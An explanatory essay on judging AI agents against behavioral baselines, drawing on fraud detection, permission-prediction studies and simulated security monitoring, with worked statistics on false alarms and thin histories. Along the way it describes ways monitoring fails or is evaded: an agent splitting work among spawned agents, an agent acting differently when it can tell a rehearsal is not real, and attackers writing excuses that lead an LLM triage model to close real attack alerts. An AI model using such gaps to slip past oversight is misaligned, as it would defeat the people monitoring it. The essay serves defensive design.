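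Both comparisons are valid. The count per employee helps show whether people are asking for more than their jobs require, while the total helps show how much a single failure could expose. A thief with one employee's password could take about 40 records a day without exceeding that employee's usual volume, but a thief who controlled the agent could take 4,000 without exceeding the agent's.

Comparing the agent with its own past avoids the absurd score, but it can hide misuse by one person. The company therefore needs to check both the agent's daily total and its count for each employee. Suppose the total has a standard deviation of 300. If one employee has the agent open 600 records instead of 40, the total rises to 4,560, a z-score of only 1.9, while the employee's own count has a z-score of 37. If a fault instead makes the agent open 12 extra records for each employee, each count rises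 to 52, a z-score of only 0.8, while the total rises to 5,200, a z-score of 4.

Bolton and Hand described a similar difficulty in detecting money laundering. A series of deposits just under $10,000, then the threshold at which American banks had to report cash, is suspicious even if each deposit alone is not. Investigators can look at single transactions, accounts, businesses or rings of businesses, and may see a pattern at one level that they would miss at another. The company can compare its agent's activity at different levels only if its log shows which employee each record was for. Some records may be for nobody in particular, such as those an agent opens overnight to prepare a summary. Dividing those equally among 100 people would produce a reassuring but meaningless number.

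### What people considered and declined to do

The 40 records a day also reflect decisions that aren't in the log. An employee may have had permission to open any of 50,000 records and decided not to look up a neighbor. A clerk may have read an email about a supplier's new bank account, phoned the supplier, learned that the email was fake and deleted it. The payment log then shows only the usual payment to the usual account, as it would if the email had never arrived.

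This matters because careful people affect which payments enter the history. Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 ordinary-looking invoices, ten of them fraudulent, and a clerk catches eight of the frauds by making phone calls. The log then contains 992 payments, of which two, or 0.2%, are bad. An agent that learns from the log and pays every invoice that resembles those payments may pay all ten frauds, or 1% of the total. Its behavior would closely match the clerk's record, but its error rate would be five times as high because the clerk's calls kept eight bad payments out of the log.

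Such decisions are hard to study because few systems record them. Wang and colleagues found some indirect evidence. Skilled workers often checked intermediate results, and people working by hand on a screen could check each step as they did it instead of verifying it separately. People also went back to their instructions during long tasks more than agents did. The researchers could observe some of this because they recorded screens, keystrokes and clicks, but an ordinary access log would omit most of it.

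The manufacturer could recover some of the missing information by asking clerks to record the invoices they reject, their phone calls to suppliers and their reasons for holding payments. Logs of denied access are a poor substitute because they record only attempts that the system blocked, and so miss anything a clerk decided against doing. Even a complete record of those decisions wouldn't settle whether the clerks' conduct should be the standard for an agent.

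### Whose name is on the action

All these comparisons require knowing who acted. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied agents that employees run on their work computers without approval, and that act with the employee's access rights. They argue that behavior alone may not distinguish such an agent from an ordinary program. Their example is a pair of "behavioral twins", two scripts that connect to a remote service and run commands, and differ only in that one connects to an AI model and the other to something else. A detector that ignores which service a script connects to has to treat them alike.

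Canale and Soulis tested 12 synthetic agents and a set of ordinary programs, including twins, on one workstation. Two simple rules about processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. Their detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. The test was small, and they acknowledge that finer measures of timing and volume might separate some agents from ordinary programs. But identifying the service directly is easier than inferring it.

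Suppose a clerk opens 40 records a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and starts using an approved agent that works through the same account and opens another 400 every second day. The combined history has an average of 240 and a standard deviation of about 200. If a thief then opens 500 records in a day under the clerk's name, that count has a z-score of 1.3, compared with 31 before the agent arrived. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* includes a count of the devices using each set of credentials, which might reveal an agent running on a separate server but not one running on the clerk's laptop.

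The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Microsoft offers this through its identity service, Entra, which builds a baseline for each agent and flags unfamiliar resources or a spike in sign-ins. An agent with its own identity can still act on a particular person's behalf, which is called delegated access. Entra also flags an agent that signs in for a user whose account already looks compromised. These checks run after the sign-in that triggers them, so they can't stop it. For delegated work, the log should name both the agent and the person so the company can calculate both counts in the 4,000-record example.

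Separate identities create another problem when agents can start other agents. An agent could divide its 4,000 records among 100 new agents, each of which would handle about as few records as a clerk. Sharif's proposal would require a signed record linking each new agent to the one that started it, and would forbid the new agent from having wider permissions than that one. Software could then add up the activity of all the linked agents.

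Sharif also proposes a way for organizations to share baselines, so that an agent's history can follow it between systems. A recognized authority would sign a list of the agents in each peer group, along with the group's purpose and the dates when the list is valid. The signature is meant to stop an agent from falsely claiming membership in a group with a more permissive baseline. It proves who approved the list, but not that the agents on it behave alike.

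The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual submission, not a standard, and the April 2026 version was set to expire on October 17. That version does not include a common format for baseline records, so two companies could follow it and still produce baselines that each other's software couldn't read.

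## Judging an agent with little or no history

Software can't compare an agent's actions with its history if there is no history or the software can't read it. Engineers use the term "cold start" for the period when there is too little history to tell what is normal. Despite the name, a cold start can happen at any time, not only when an agent is new.

### Where the gap arises

Suppose the manufacturer opens a fourth plant and gives it an invoice agent. The agent has no payment history on its first day, so a novelty score flags every payment. An established agent can also lack relevant history if the company asks it to handle travel claims, connects it to a new customs program, or replaces its language model. A change of model is easy to overlook because the agent keeps the same account name and log. The log may go back years, but only the entries since the change record the current model's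 decisions.

Some agents never build up a history. In an example Pogorelec reported from a software company's security chief, AI activity on a virtual machine lasted 30 seconds. A security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. A useful baseline would have to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the agent's instructions or the program that starts it.

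Rare but legitimate events, such as the yearly closing of the books, are hard to judge even when an agent has a long record. During the closing, the manufacturer's agent may reopen settled invoices and post large corrections, as an embezzler might. Emergencies are harder still because each one is different. After a flood, the agent might need to pay a pump rental firm it has never dealt with, at 2 a.m. and at three times the normal price. Every anomaly score would be high, but wrongly blocking the payment would do serious harm.

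### What a clean record proves

Suppose the new plant's agent takes 300 actions and none of them is harmful. If p is the true rate of harmful actions, and the actions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If an agent has taken n actions and none were harmful, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of harmful actions at about 3/n. After 300 harmless actions, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would finish those 300 in about 43 minutes, and a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful actions a day.

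Bringing the limit down to one harmful action a day takes 30,000 clean actions, or three days of work. Someone has to confirm that all 30,000 were harmless, because a log without alarms doesn't prove it. The actions also may not be independent. If the 300 came from ten invoices, and the agent either understands an invoice or misreads all of it, the company has effectively seen only ten cases, and the exact limit for ten clean cases is 26%.

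The rule of three applies to one kind of event that the company has defined in advance. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, covers a different problem, which is how often the agent will do something of a type that isn't in the log. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 logged actions into types, such as "pay this supplier into this account", and 60 of the actions are of types that occur exactly once. Then

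chance that the next action is of a new type ≈ 60/1,000 = 6%

If you remove each action from the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 999, it will be missing only for those 60. So an action picked at random from the log is new relative to the rest 6% of the time, and the next action should be new about as often.

At 10,000 actions a day, a company that sent every new type of action to a person would at first send about 600 a day. That number falls as the log grows, but how quickly depends on the work. The mail program that Forrest and colleagues studied soon produced almost nothing new, whereas an agent that acts on whatever arrives by email may keep producing new types for years. The company could send fewer by defining types more broadly, but it would then treat payments into unknown accounts as familiar.

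Both calculations assume that the next action happens under the same conditions as the logged ones. A log that runs from March to November gives a fair estimate for an ordinary day in late November, but not for the year-end closing of the books.

### Learning periods

Security software often waits until it has enough history to judge a new user. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection, which looks for signs of stolen accounts, includes two examples. The atypical travel check looks for sign-ins from places too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in the time, taking into account where the user normally is. It has an initial learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Another check looks for sign-ins from an unfamiliar location, device, browser or network. Microsoft turns this check off for new users until the software has gathered enough information,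 which takes at least five days. A user who has been inactive for a long time can go back into learning mode.

New accounts therefore get less scrutiny from this check than established ones. Checks that don't depend on the user's habits can still work, such as comparing passwords with leaked ones or looking for internet addresses that known attackers use. But a thief who signs in from an ordinary laptop during the first five days won't set off the check for unfamiliar devices, and the software may learn to treat the thief's habits as normal for the account. Someone who takes over a long-abandoned account could have the same advantage. If the check were left on, it would produce so many alerts that the staff would soon stop reading them, because nearly everything about a new user is unfamiliar.

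These learning periods suit people better than agents. Ten logins might cover a week or two of a clerk's work, but an agent could sign in ten times in ten minutes during a single task. For an agent, it would make more sense to end the learning period once new types of action have become rare, for example when the Good-Turing estimate falls below 0.5%. The company would still need to restart the learning period after changing the model.

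*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals in a November 2026 Abnormal AI survey said they couldn't establish safe baselines for agents. About two in five called their organizations very or extremely effective at this, which leaves only about one in seven in between. The split may be so sharp because some respondents were thinking of agents that repeat a fixed routine and others of agents that choose their own steps. About 72% also said their organizations were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human accounts than from people, which is plausible for a backup script that runs every night. The answers are self-assessments, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in showing that companies need help with baselines.

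### Borrowing from other agents

A company that doesn't want to wait can start the new agent with a baseline from similar agents and shift toward the agent's own record as it grows. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on few data toward the group's average:

estimate = w × (agent's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of actions the agent has taken, and k is the variance of one agent's actions around its own average, divided by the variance of the agents' averages around the group's. The more alike the agents are, the larger k is, and the more actions an agent must take before its own record outweighs the group's average.

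Suppose payments by the manufacturer's existing agents average $4,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000 among a single agent's payments and $1,000 among the agents' averages. Then k = 3,000²/1,000² = 9. If the new agent's first nine payments average $7,000, w is 0.5 and the estimate is $5,500. If the agent's average is still $7,000 after 81 payments, w is 0.9 and the estimate is $6,700.

The method goes wrong when the new agent doesn't belong in the group. If the fourth plant buys steel and the others buy cardboard, its ordinary payments will look too large for weeks. The manufacturer also has only three existing agents, so a variance calculated from their averages is little better than a guess. And some of the most important facts can't be averaged. The typical payment at other plants doesn't show whether a new supplier's bank account is genuine, although it would help to know that another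 plant had paid into the same account for years without complaint.

### Rehearsal and narrow permissions

The manufacturer could also create a history by running the agent in a test environment, with copies of old invoices and no real money. This is especially useful after a change of model, because it can give the old and new models the same invoices and examine every difference. It can also replay last year's closing of the books in June, and add forged invoices that the live record might not contain.

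However, a rehearsal covers only the cases the testers include. If the agent handles 3,000 test invoices without a mistake, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its error rate, but only for invoices like those in the test. The mix of cases is artificial, so their frequencies are a poor baseline for live work. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the payments aren't real. Detectors trained on recorded tasks similarly tend to lose accuracy on tasks they haven't seen.

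A more cautious approach is to start the agent with narrow permissions and widen them as its record improves. The agent at the fourth plant might start by paying invoices under $500 without review, while the company's existing procedure still covers everything else. The limit caps the damage from any one payment, but it also restricts what the company can learn. A year of $300 payments without a mistake is good evidence that the agent will handle the next one correctly, but very weak evidence that it would handle a $50,000 payment correctly.

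*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that expands the range of actions it can take without approval in this way. The software scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. The score determines whether the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a note for later inspection, or waits for the developer. The software adjusts the weights after every decision, and developers can set fixed rules that the learned score can't override. Because it initially has no history to learn from, it starts with weights trained on invented decisions.

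Shukla and colleagues tested this design on a very small scale. They gave the software 20 invented decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed them three times, and then had the agent carry out two programming tasks involving 11 changes. With the cautious history, the agent asked for approval six times, including all four times that a second AI model judged necessary. With the permissive history, it asked four times, although the second model judged no questions necessary. The coding agent Claude Code, given the cautious preferences as written rules, asked only twice and missed two of the four questions judged necessary. These results show that the mechanism responds to the history it is given, but not that it would respond well to a real developer's history.

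Trust may also grow too quickly. In one example, five approvals of changes to a minor file make the software less likely to ask about that file in future sessions. Even if all five changes were harmless, five clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Some of the approvals may be mistakes. When Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Each of those bugs would enter the history as an approval and make the software less likely to ask next time.

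### Asking a person

People can judge actions that have no precedent, so companies often send unfamiliar actions to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well this works by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

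People who had to approve every action separately let through 40% of the unnecessary ones, meaning those that went beyond the task. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven unnecessary ones, and let through 46% of those seven. Members of a third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. About 60% of all the unnecessary actions went ahead in this group.

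Most of the unnecessary actions were fairly minor, and nobody's money was at stake. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome from an assistant. But more than a third of the people who approved actions one at a time let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same share let it read their bank transactions. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with standing rules, so the comparison was not fully random.

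That group averaged about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, a clerk at the manufacturer could review 600 unfamiliar actions a day in 80 minutes. Eight seconds is enough time to read a supplier's name, but not to make the phone call needed to check a new bank account.

Using another AI model to judge an agent's actions doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* evaluated the permission checkers in three widely used coding agents. These checkers need no history because they use a language model to decide whether an action falls within the user's request, but they approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that didn't. As the title indicates, they did better when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorized.

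Human approvals also vary in how useful they are for building a future baseline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary pay less attention to its individual requests for approval. Their approvals may mean only that they saw nothing alarming on the screen. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. An organization that keeps no usable record will have little more basis for judging an agent after a year than it had on the first day.

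### Predicting the person's answer

If people answer similar questions consistently, software could learn to answer for them and ask only when it is unsure. Researchers tried this on smartphones before agents became common. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days and periodically asked them whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to something sensitive, such as their location.

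Phones at the time typically prompted the user once, when an app first requested access, and applied that answer from then on. This rule matched users' later answers 84% of the time. It fails because circumstances change. For example, someone may be happy for a map app to use their location while they are looking at it, but not while it runs in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues built a model that also considered the circumstances of each request, the user's past decisions in similar situations and habits such as locking the screen. It predicted users' answers 95% to 97% of the time. A novelty score that treats an action as familiar after one approval has the same flaw as the phones' rule, because it ignores changes in circumstances.

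Agents are harder to predict for, because they ask for a much wider range of things. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data an AI assistant should be able to share in various imagined situations. They then used a language model to predict each person's decisions from that person's earlier ones, together with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. Each query to the assistant could involve several pieces of data. The results improved with the number of earlier queries the model could draw on:

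| Earlier queries | Correct predictions | Wrongly granted, of requests the person would refuse | Wrongly refused, of requests the person would grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67% | 31% | 34% |
| **1–4** | 78% | 25% | 21% |
| **2–8** | 82% | 21% | 16% |
| **3–12** | 84% | 19% | 15% |
| **4–16** | 85% | 15% | 15% |

With no earlier decisions, the model had to rely on information such as the person's age and attitude to privacy. It was right 67% of the time, slightly less often than a program that granted every request, which would have been right 69% of the time because people granted most requests. The first few queries produced the largest gain. Even with the full history, the model granted about one in seven of the requests that people would have refused.

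These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on decisions that people had marked "always" or "never" and left out one-time answers. Accepting only the model's most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94%, but that settled just 26% of requests and left the rest to the user. The model also did poorly on some of the most sensitive data. It was right only 59% of the time on payment details, mostly because it refused requests that people would have granted. When the recommendation drawn from similar people was wrong, the model still tended to follow it, and borrowing from similar agents has the same weakness.

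People's preferences also change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes letting learned preferences fade over time, so an old approval would not authorize an agent indefinitely, as an "always allow" setting does. But this would work badly for annual events. If approvals faded over six months, the manufacturer's agent would have to ask about most of the closing again every year.

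More history can help software predict a person's answers more accurately without making those answers any better. When the assistant in Wu and colleagues' study presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Software that acted on perfect predictions of those answers would score 100% for accuracy while sharing the same unnecessary data.

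## False alarms and missed harm in fraud detection and account monitoring

Phone companies, banks and computer security teams have used past behavior to detect misuse for long enough to measure how often the method fails. The two most important measures are recall, the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. High precision is usually harder to achieve because harmful cases are rare.

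### Why rare harm produces false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The company's detector flags 99% of harmful actions (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Each day it flags nearly all of the ten harmful actions, but also about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alerts point to real harm (its precision).

If b is the share of all actions that are harmful (the base rate), R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then

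precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Here b, the share of actions that are harmful, is 0.00001. Raising recall to 100% would leave precision at about 1%, because there are only ten harmful actions to find. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise precision to about 50%.

People who judge a detector by its recall and false-alarm rate alone commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the consequences for a small office with a couple of dozen computer users. Axelsson assumed that the office's machines produced a million log records a day, and that two attempted break-ins a day left ten records each. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real. With 70% recall, the share would fall only to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1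 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real even if recall were perfect. Axelsson doubted that even systems looking for specific forbidden behavior could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching more than half of the break-ins. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values.

The manufacturer's payment software has higher precision than the system in the million-action example, despite a much worse false-alarm rate. It wrongly flags 285 of 9,980 harmless payments a year, or 2.9%. Its precision is still 5%, because one payment in 500 is harmful, compared with one action in 100,000 in the million-action example. Customers therefore learn little from a vendor's false-alarm rate about how useful the alerts will be unless they also know how common harm is.

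The company can also improve precision by judging larger units, such as whole tasks. If its agents take ten actions per task and the software gives one verdict per task, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. If the ten harmful actions belong to ten different tasks, precision rises to about 9%. However, a task with ten actions has ten chances to look odd, so the false-alarm rate may rise.

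When harm is rare, the absence of an alarm also looks more reassuring than it is. In the example, more than 99.9999% of the actions the detector doesn't flag are harmless. But with the detector switched off, 99.999% of unflagged actions would still be harmless. With harm this rare, almost all unflagged actions will be harmless under nearly any detector.

### Profiles of phone customers

In the 1990s, criminals copied the identification numbers that mobile phones broadcast and programmed them into other phones. Calls from these cloned phones went on the real customer's bill. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, built software to find the affected accounts from four months of call records in the New York area.

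They first tried to classify each call as fraudulent or legitimate, and failed. Customers' habits vary too much, and a call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but strange for someone from Boston. They therefore judged a whole day of one customer's calls at a time, in three steps:

1. Within each account that had suffered fraud, the software looked for rules that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. In one example, 89% of an account's night calls from the Bronx were fraudulent. The software then kept 99 rules that between them covered many accounts.
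2. It turned each rule into measures of one customer's habits. If a customer usually spends five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes scores 5. The first 30 days of each account, which were known to be free of fraud, supplied the averages.
3. It learned how much weight to give each measure and how high the weighted total should be before it raised an alarm. Only 11 of the 198 measures survived this step.

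Fawcett and Provost estimated that a false alarm cost $5 in analyst time and missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute. They tested their system and several alternatives on sets of 5,000 customer-days, adjusting each detector once to maximize accuracy and once to minimize cost.

| Detector | Best accuracy | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarms at all** | 80% | $18,111 |
| **Overlapping calls and impossible travel** | 82% | $17,578 |
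| **Jumps in total usage** | 88% | $6,938 |
| **Thirteen existing methods combined** | 90% | $6,557 |
| **Learned customer profiles** | 92% | $5,403 |
| **Learned profiles and existing methods** | 92% | $5,078 |

The second row is the closest to a fixed rule. If one phone number makes two calls at once, two people are almost certainly using it. Alarms from these checks were usually right, but many days of fraud involved no overlapping calls or impossible journeys. The profiles saved far more money because they could detect a change in habits even when neither occurred.

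The accuracy figures depend on how common fraud is, and Fawcett and Provost built their test sets so that 20% of the days contained fraud. A detector with 92% accuracy makes 400 mistakes in 5,000 days. If half were false alarms and half were missed frauds, recall and precision would both be 80%. With the same error rates, precision would be 1.6% if only one day in 1,000 involved fraud. The company could raise the alarm threshold to suit the lower rate of fraud. This kind of adjustment consistently saved money in Fawcett and Provost's tests, but it would also let more fraud through.

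The system also learned from 879 accounts which departures from habit tend to accompany fraud, and ignored the rest. A sudden run of evening calls, for example, turned out to be a good sign of cloning. Most operators of AI agents lack comparable examples. The manufacturer has years of ordinary payments, but perhaps a few dozen known frauds and no examples of an agent that has gone wrong. Its software can measure how unusual an action is, but it has too few examples to identify which kinds of unusual action matter.

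### Labels that arrive late or never

To measure recall and precision, someone has to find out which cases were harmful. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how a card company does this, based on their industrial partner's system.

A card payment goes through if it passes basic checks, such as the PIN and the available balance, and a set of fixed blocking rules that ignore the cardholder's history. Software then scores the payment by comparing it with the cardholder's usual spending, so history is used to flag payments for review rather than to block them. Investigators phone the cardholders about the highest-scoring payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. They have time to check only a few a day.

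Cardholders label some of the remaining payments by disputing them, often weeks later. The company eventually counts everything else as genuine, including any fraud the cardholder never noticed. Suppose investigators find 60 out of 100 frauds, cardholders dispute another 25, and nobody notices the other 15. The company would calculate its recall as 60 out of 85, or 71%, when it is really 60%. The 15 missed frauds also go into the training data as examples of normal spending.

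Investigators' labels arrive quickly but cover only payments the software already found suspicious. If thieves adopt a method that scores low, investigators won't see it, and the software learns nothing about it until customers dispute the payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) got more precise alerts by training one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combining their scores. Training a single model on both would have mixed a small, recent and unrepresentative sample with a large, old one.

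Labeling a record as fraud can even alter the record itself. In the phone company data that Fawcett and Provost used, refunding a fraudulent call sometimes erased or replaced fields in the call record. Their software learned to treat these altered values as strong signs of fraud. The researchers deleted those records because the values changed only after the company had found and refunded the fraud. An organization that trains a detector on its own incident files could easily run into the same problem.

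Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their approach on more than 75 million online card payments over three years. They argue that detectors are best judged by how many frauds they find among the payments investigators have time to check. Companies rarely publish such figures for their live systems. Fawcett and Provost complained in 1997 that fraud departments and vendors kept secret both the amount of fraud and their success in catching it.

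Despite these problems, fraud is a favorable case for detectors that learn from the past. Phone customers and cardholders get a bill, and many complain if it is wrong. If the manufacturer's agent sends the box supplier's money to a thief, the supplier will ask where its payment is. The loss can also be measured in money, which makes it fairly easy to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

Many of the harms an agent could cause have no such victim to report them. An employee will probably never find out that an agent read their personnel file without good reason. Nobody disputes the manager's monthly consulting invoice, because the only victim is the company that approved it. To learn how often it misses cases like these, a company would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged actions, and by the rule of three it might need tens of thousands.

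### Account monitoring in a simulated company

Security teams rarely know how many intruders they have missed, so researchers often simulate companies in which they know about every attack. Canale's simulated company, for example, has 200 people and 35 log sources that produce about 415,000 events a day. The log sources are modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, such as someone signing in to an account from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later, or a service copying whole tables of user data. It also includes harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access to repair a fault.

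The baseline detector learned what was normal for each person, device, service, job and software container. It raised an alarm for unusual activity, such as a person's first use of an application, a volume far from the average, or activity at an hour when the person almost never worked. Canale ran the company ten times, for 36 hours each, and used the first 12 hours of each run to train the detector.

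Because analysts have limited time, he also ranked each method's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false alarms exceeded ten a day.

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patterns of known attacks** | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| **Baselines alone** | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| **Rules adjusted for local exceptions** | 60% | 62 | 52% |
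| **Baselines and unadjusted rules, combined by rarity** | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| **Baselines and adjusted rules, combined by rarity** | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| **The same, with risk shared between linked accounts and devices** | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The baselines raised 317 false alarms in about 415,000 events, a low rate of roughly 1 in 1,300. But an analyst who could tolerate only ten false alarms a day would find 7% of the attacks.

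Combining signals by rarity, with the discount for rules that fire often, made a large difference. But the jump from 7% to 49% can't be credited to baselines alone, because the combined method also used signals from written rules. Rules with local exceptions did slightly better than 49% without any baselines. The software built the exceptions by noting which rules regularly fired on harmless activity, so history helped to silence rules as well as raise alarms. Using the adjusted rules and baselines together gave the best results.

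The baselines found 57% of attacks involving people's accounts, but only 38% of attacks involving services, machines and other non-human identities. This gives some reason to doubt the confidence about non-human accounts expressed in the Abnormal AI survey, at least where those accounts do varied work.

Baselines should help most against attacks that nobody has anticipated. Canale tested this by writing ten of the 26 attack types after he had fixed the rules. The adjusted rules had a detection rate of 85% on the older types and 22% on the newer ones. Adding baselines and combining the signals by rarity raised the rate on the older types to 90% but left the rate on the newer ones at 22%. When the method also shared risk between linked accounts and devices, it reached 30% on the newer types. These results count against the claim that adding behavioral monitoring to a company's rules will protect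 it from new attacks, though they don't isolate the effect of the baselines.

Attacks were harder to detect at a larger scale. When Canale multiplied the number of people and the amount of traffic by ten, one of the better methods went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%, with false alarms limited to ten a day. A company that deploys many agents may see a similar effect without hiring anyone, because the agents add to the ordinary activity that analysts have to search for attacks.

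### What the simulation leaves out

Most of the simulation's simplifications help the detectors. Every system keeps a log, and reliable tables link each device to its owner and each job to its service. Canale therefore describes the positive results as best cases. The simulated people are also too alike. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone is equally active and 1 means one person does everything, they score 0.05, while the outside datasets he used for comparison score 0.25 to 0.70. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when he made people more varied.

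The simulated company has about 35 attacks a day, which also makes alerts look more useful than they would be at a company attacked less often. If a company had the same number of false alarms but one attack a month, the baselines would produce about 17,000 false alarms for each attack they found. A method that found 49% of attacks at ten false alarms a day would still produce about 600 for each attack it found.

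The baselines had only 12 hours to learn before the test began, a simplification that puts them at a disadvantage. They kept learning during the test, but a real company would normally give them weeks. A person who opens the payroll system every Friday would look suspicious in a 36-hour run that included a Friday.

### Insiders and intruders in other datasets

Canale also tried the methods on two public datasets that others had made. The first, CERT r4.2, is another simulation. It covers 17 months of sign-ins, email, web use, file activity and device use by about 1,000 employees, with 70 cases of insider misconduct in the test period. This time the methods learned their baselines from 30 days of activity.

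They found 89% of the insiders, with 291 false alarms a day. Two methods that combine signals found 46% and 47%, with 1.5 and 5.4 false alarms a day. Canale sees the same trade-off as in his own simulation, but the methods rank differently when false alarms are limited to ten a day. Within that limit, the baselines alone found 53% of the insiders, and the rarity-weighted method, which had performed well in the simulated company, found only 30%. The longer learning period may have helped the baselines. The combined methods also had less varied evidence, because the written rules didn't fit this dataset. A company can't assume that the best method in one simulation will be the best on its own logs.

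The second dataset contains 1.05 billion real sign-in records from 58 days at Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL). During that period, a red team (testers acting as attackers) broke into accounts. After a week of learning, the baselines detected 37% of the 169 red-team cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day, or about 26,000 false alarms for each case detected.

Combining the signals by rarity cut alerts to three a day, none of them correct. Only one method found anything when limited to ten false alarms a day, or even to 100. It added a neural network that had learned which users and machines normally connect, and it raised one correct alert, whose evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

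The red team signed in to machines that the accounts hadn't used before, but legitimate users did the same millions of times. Because the rule fired so often, the rarity weighting reduced each of these signals almost to nothing, and with only one type of log there was no other evidence to support the signals that came from the red team. A company that logs an agent's sign-ins but not its tool calls would have much the same problem.

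A detector can avoid most false alarms by responding only to large changes, but then it misses more harm. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, set up a small network and produced 75 sign-in scenarios, 51 of them suspicious. The statistical detector in OpenSearch, a program for searching and monitoring logs, raised no false alarms on the other 24, but it missed 38 of the suspicious ones, or 74.5%. Wazuh, a rule-based monitoring program, missed 68.6% of them. Wazuh flags only activity that matches a rule, and OpenSearch flags only a large enough departure from the earlier pattern, so both may miss an attacker who tries a few passwords an hour from changing internet addresses.

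A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed only six of the 51 and raised two false alarms. Henshaw and Karmakar helped it by providing a description of each scenario and a list of seven behavioral cues to consider. The result suggests that much of the evidence was in what the events meant together, which a count of failed sign-ins doesn't capture.

### How many alarms people can handle

Early fraud systems lacked computing power as well as staff. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, a paper on telephone fraud, explains that a phone company has to screen each call faster than new calls arrive, sometimes on computers designed for billing. Computing is now a minor expense. In Canale's tests, each detector cost less than $0.0003 per million events, and people's attention was the main constraint. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, 317 false alarms take more than 26 hours, so a company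 would need over three full-time analysts a day to dismiss them.

Analysts may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson expected that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He cited old advice among security specialists that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that fraud investigators may ignore further alerts after too many false ones. Neither paper measured this effect, but if it occurs, a detector's measured recall overstates how much harm the organization stops.

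Many companies would now have a language model read the alerts first. When Canale tried this, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed so many real alerts that 31% to 44% of the detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. Attackers could get more real alerts dismissed by writing plausible excuses in fields they controlled, such as a note that an emergency repair had been authorized. When an attacker had up to eight tries at an excuse for each alert, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, closed 56% of the attack alerts it had initially kept open.

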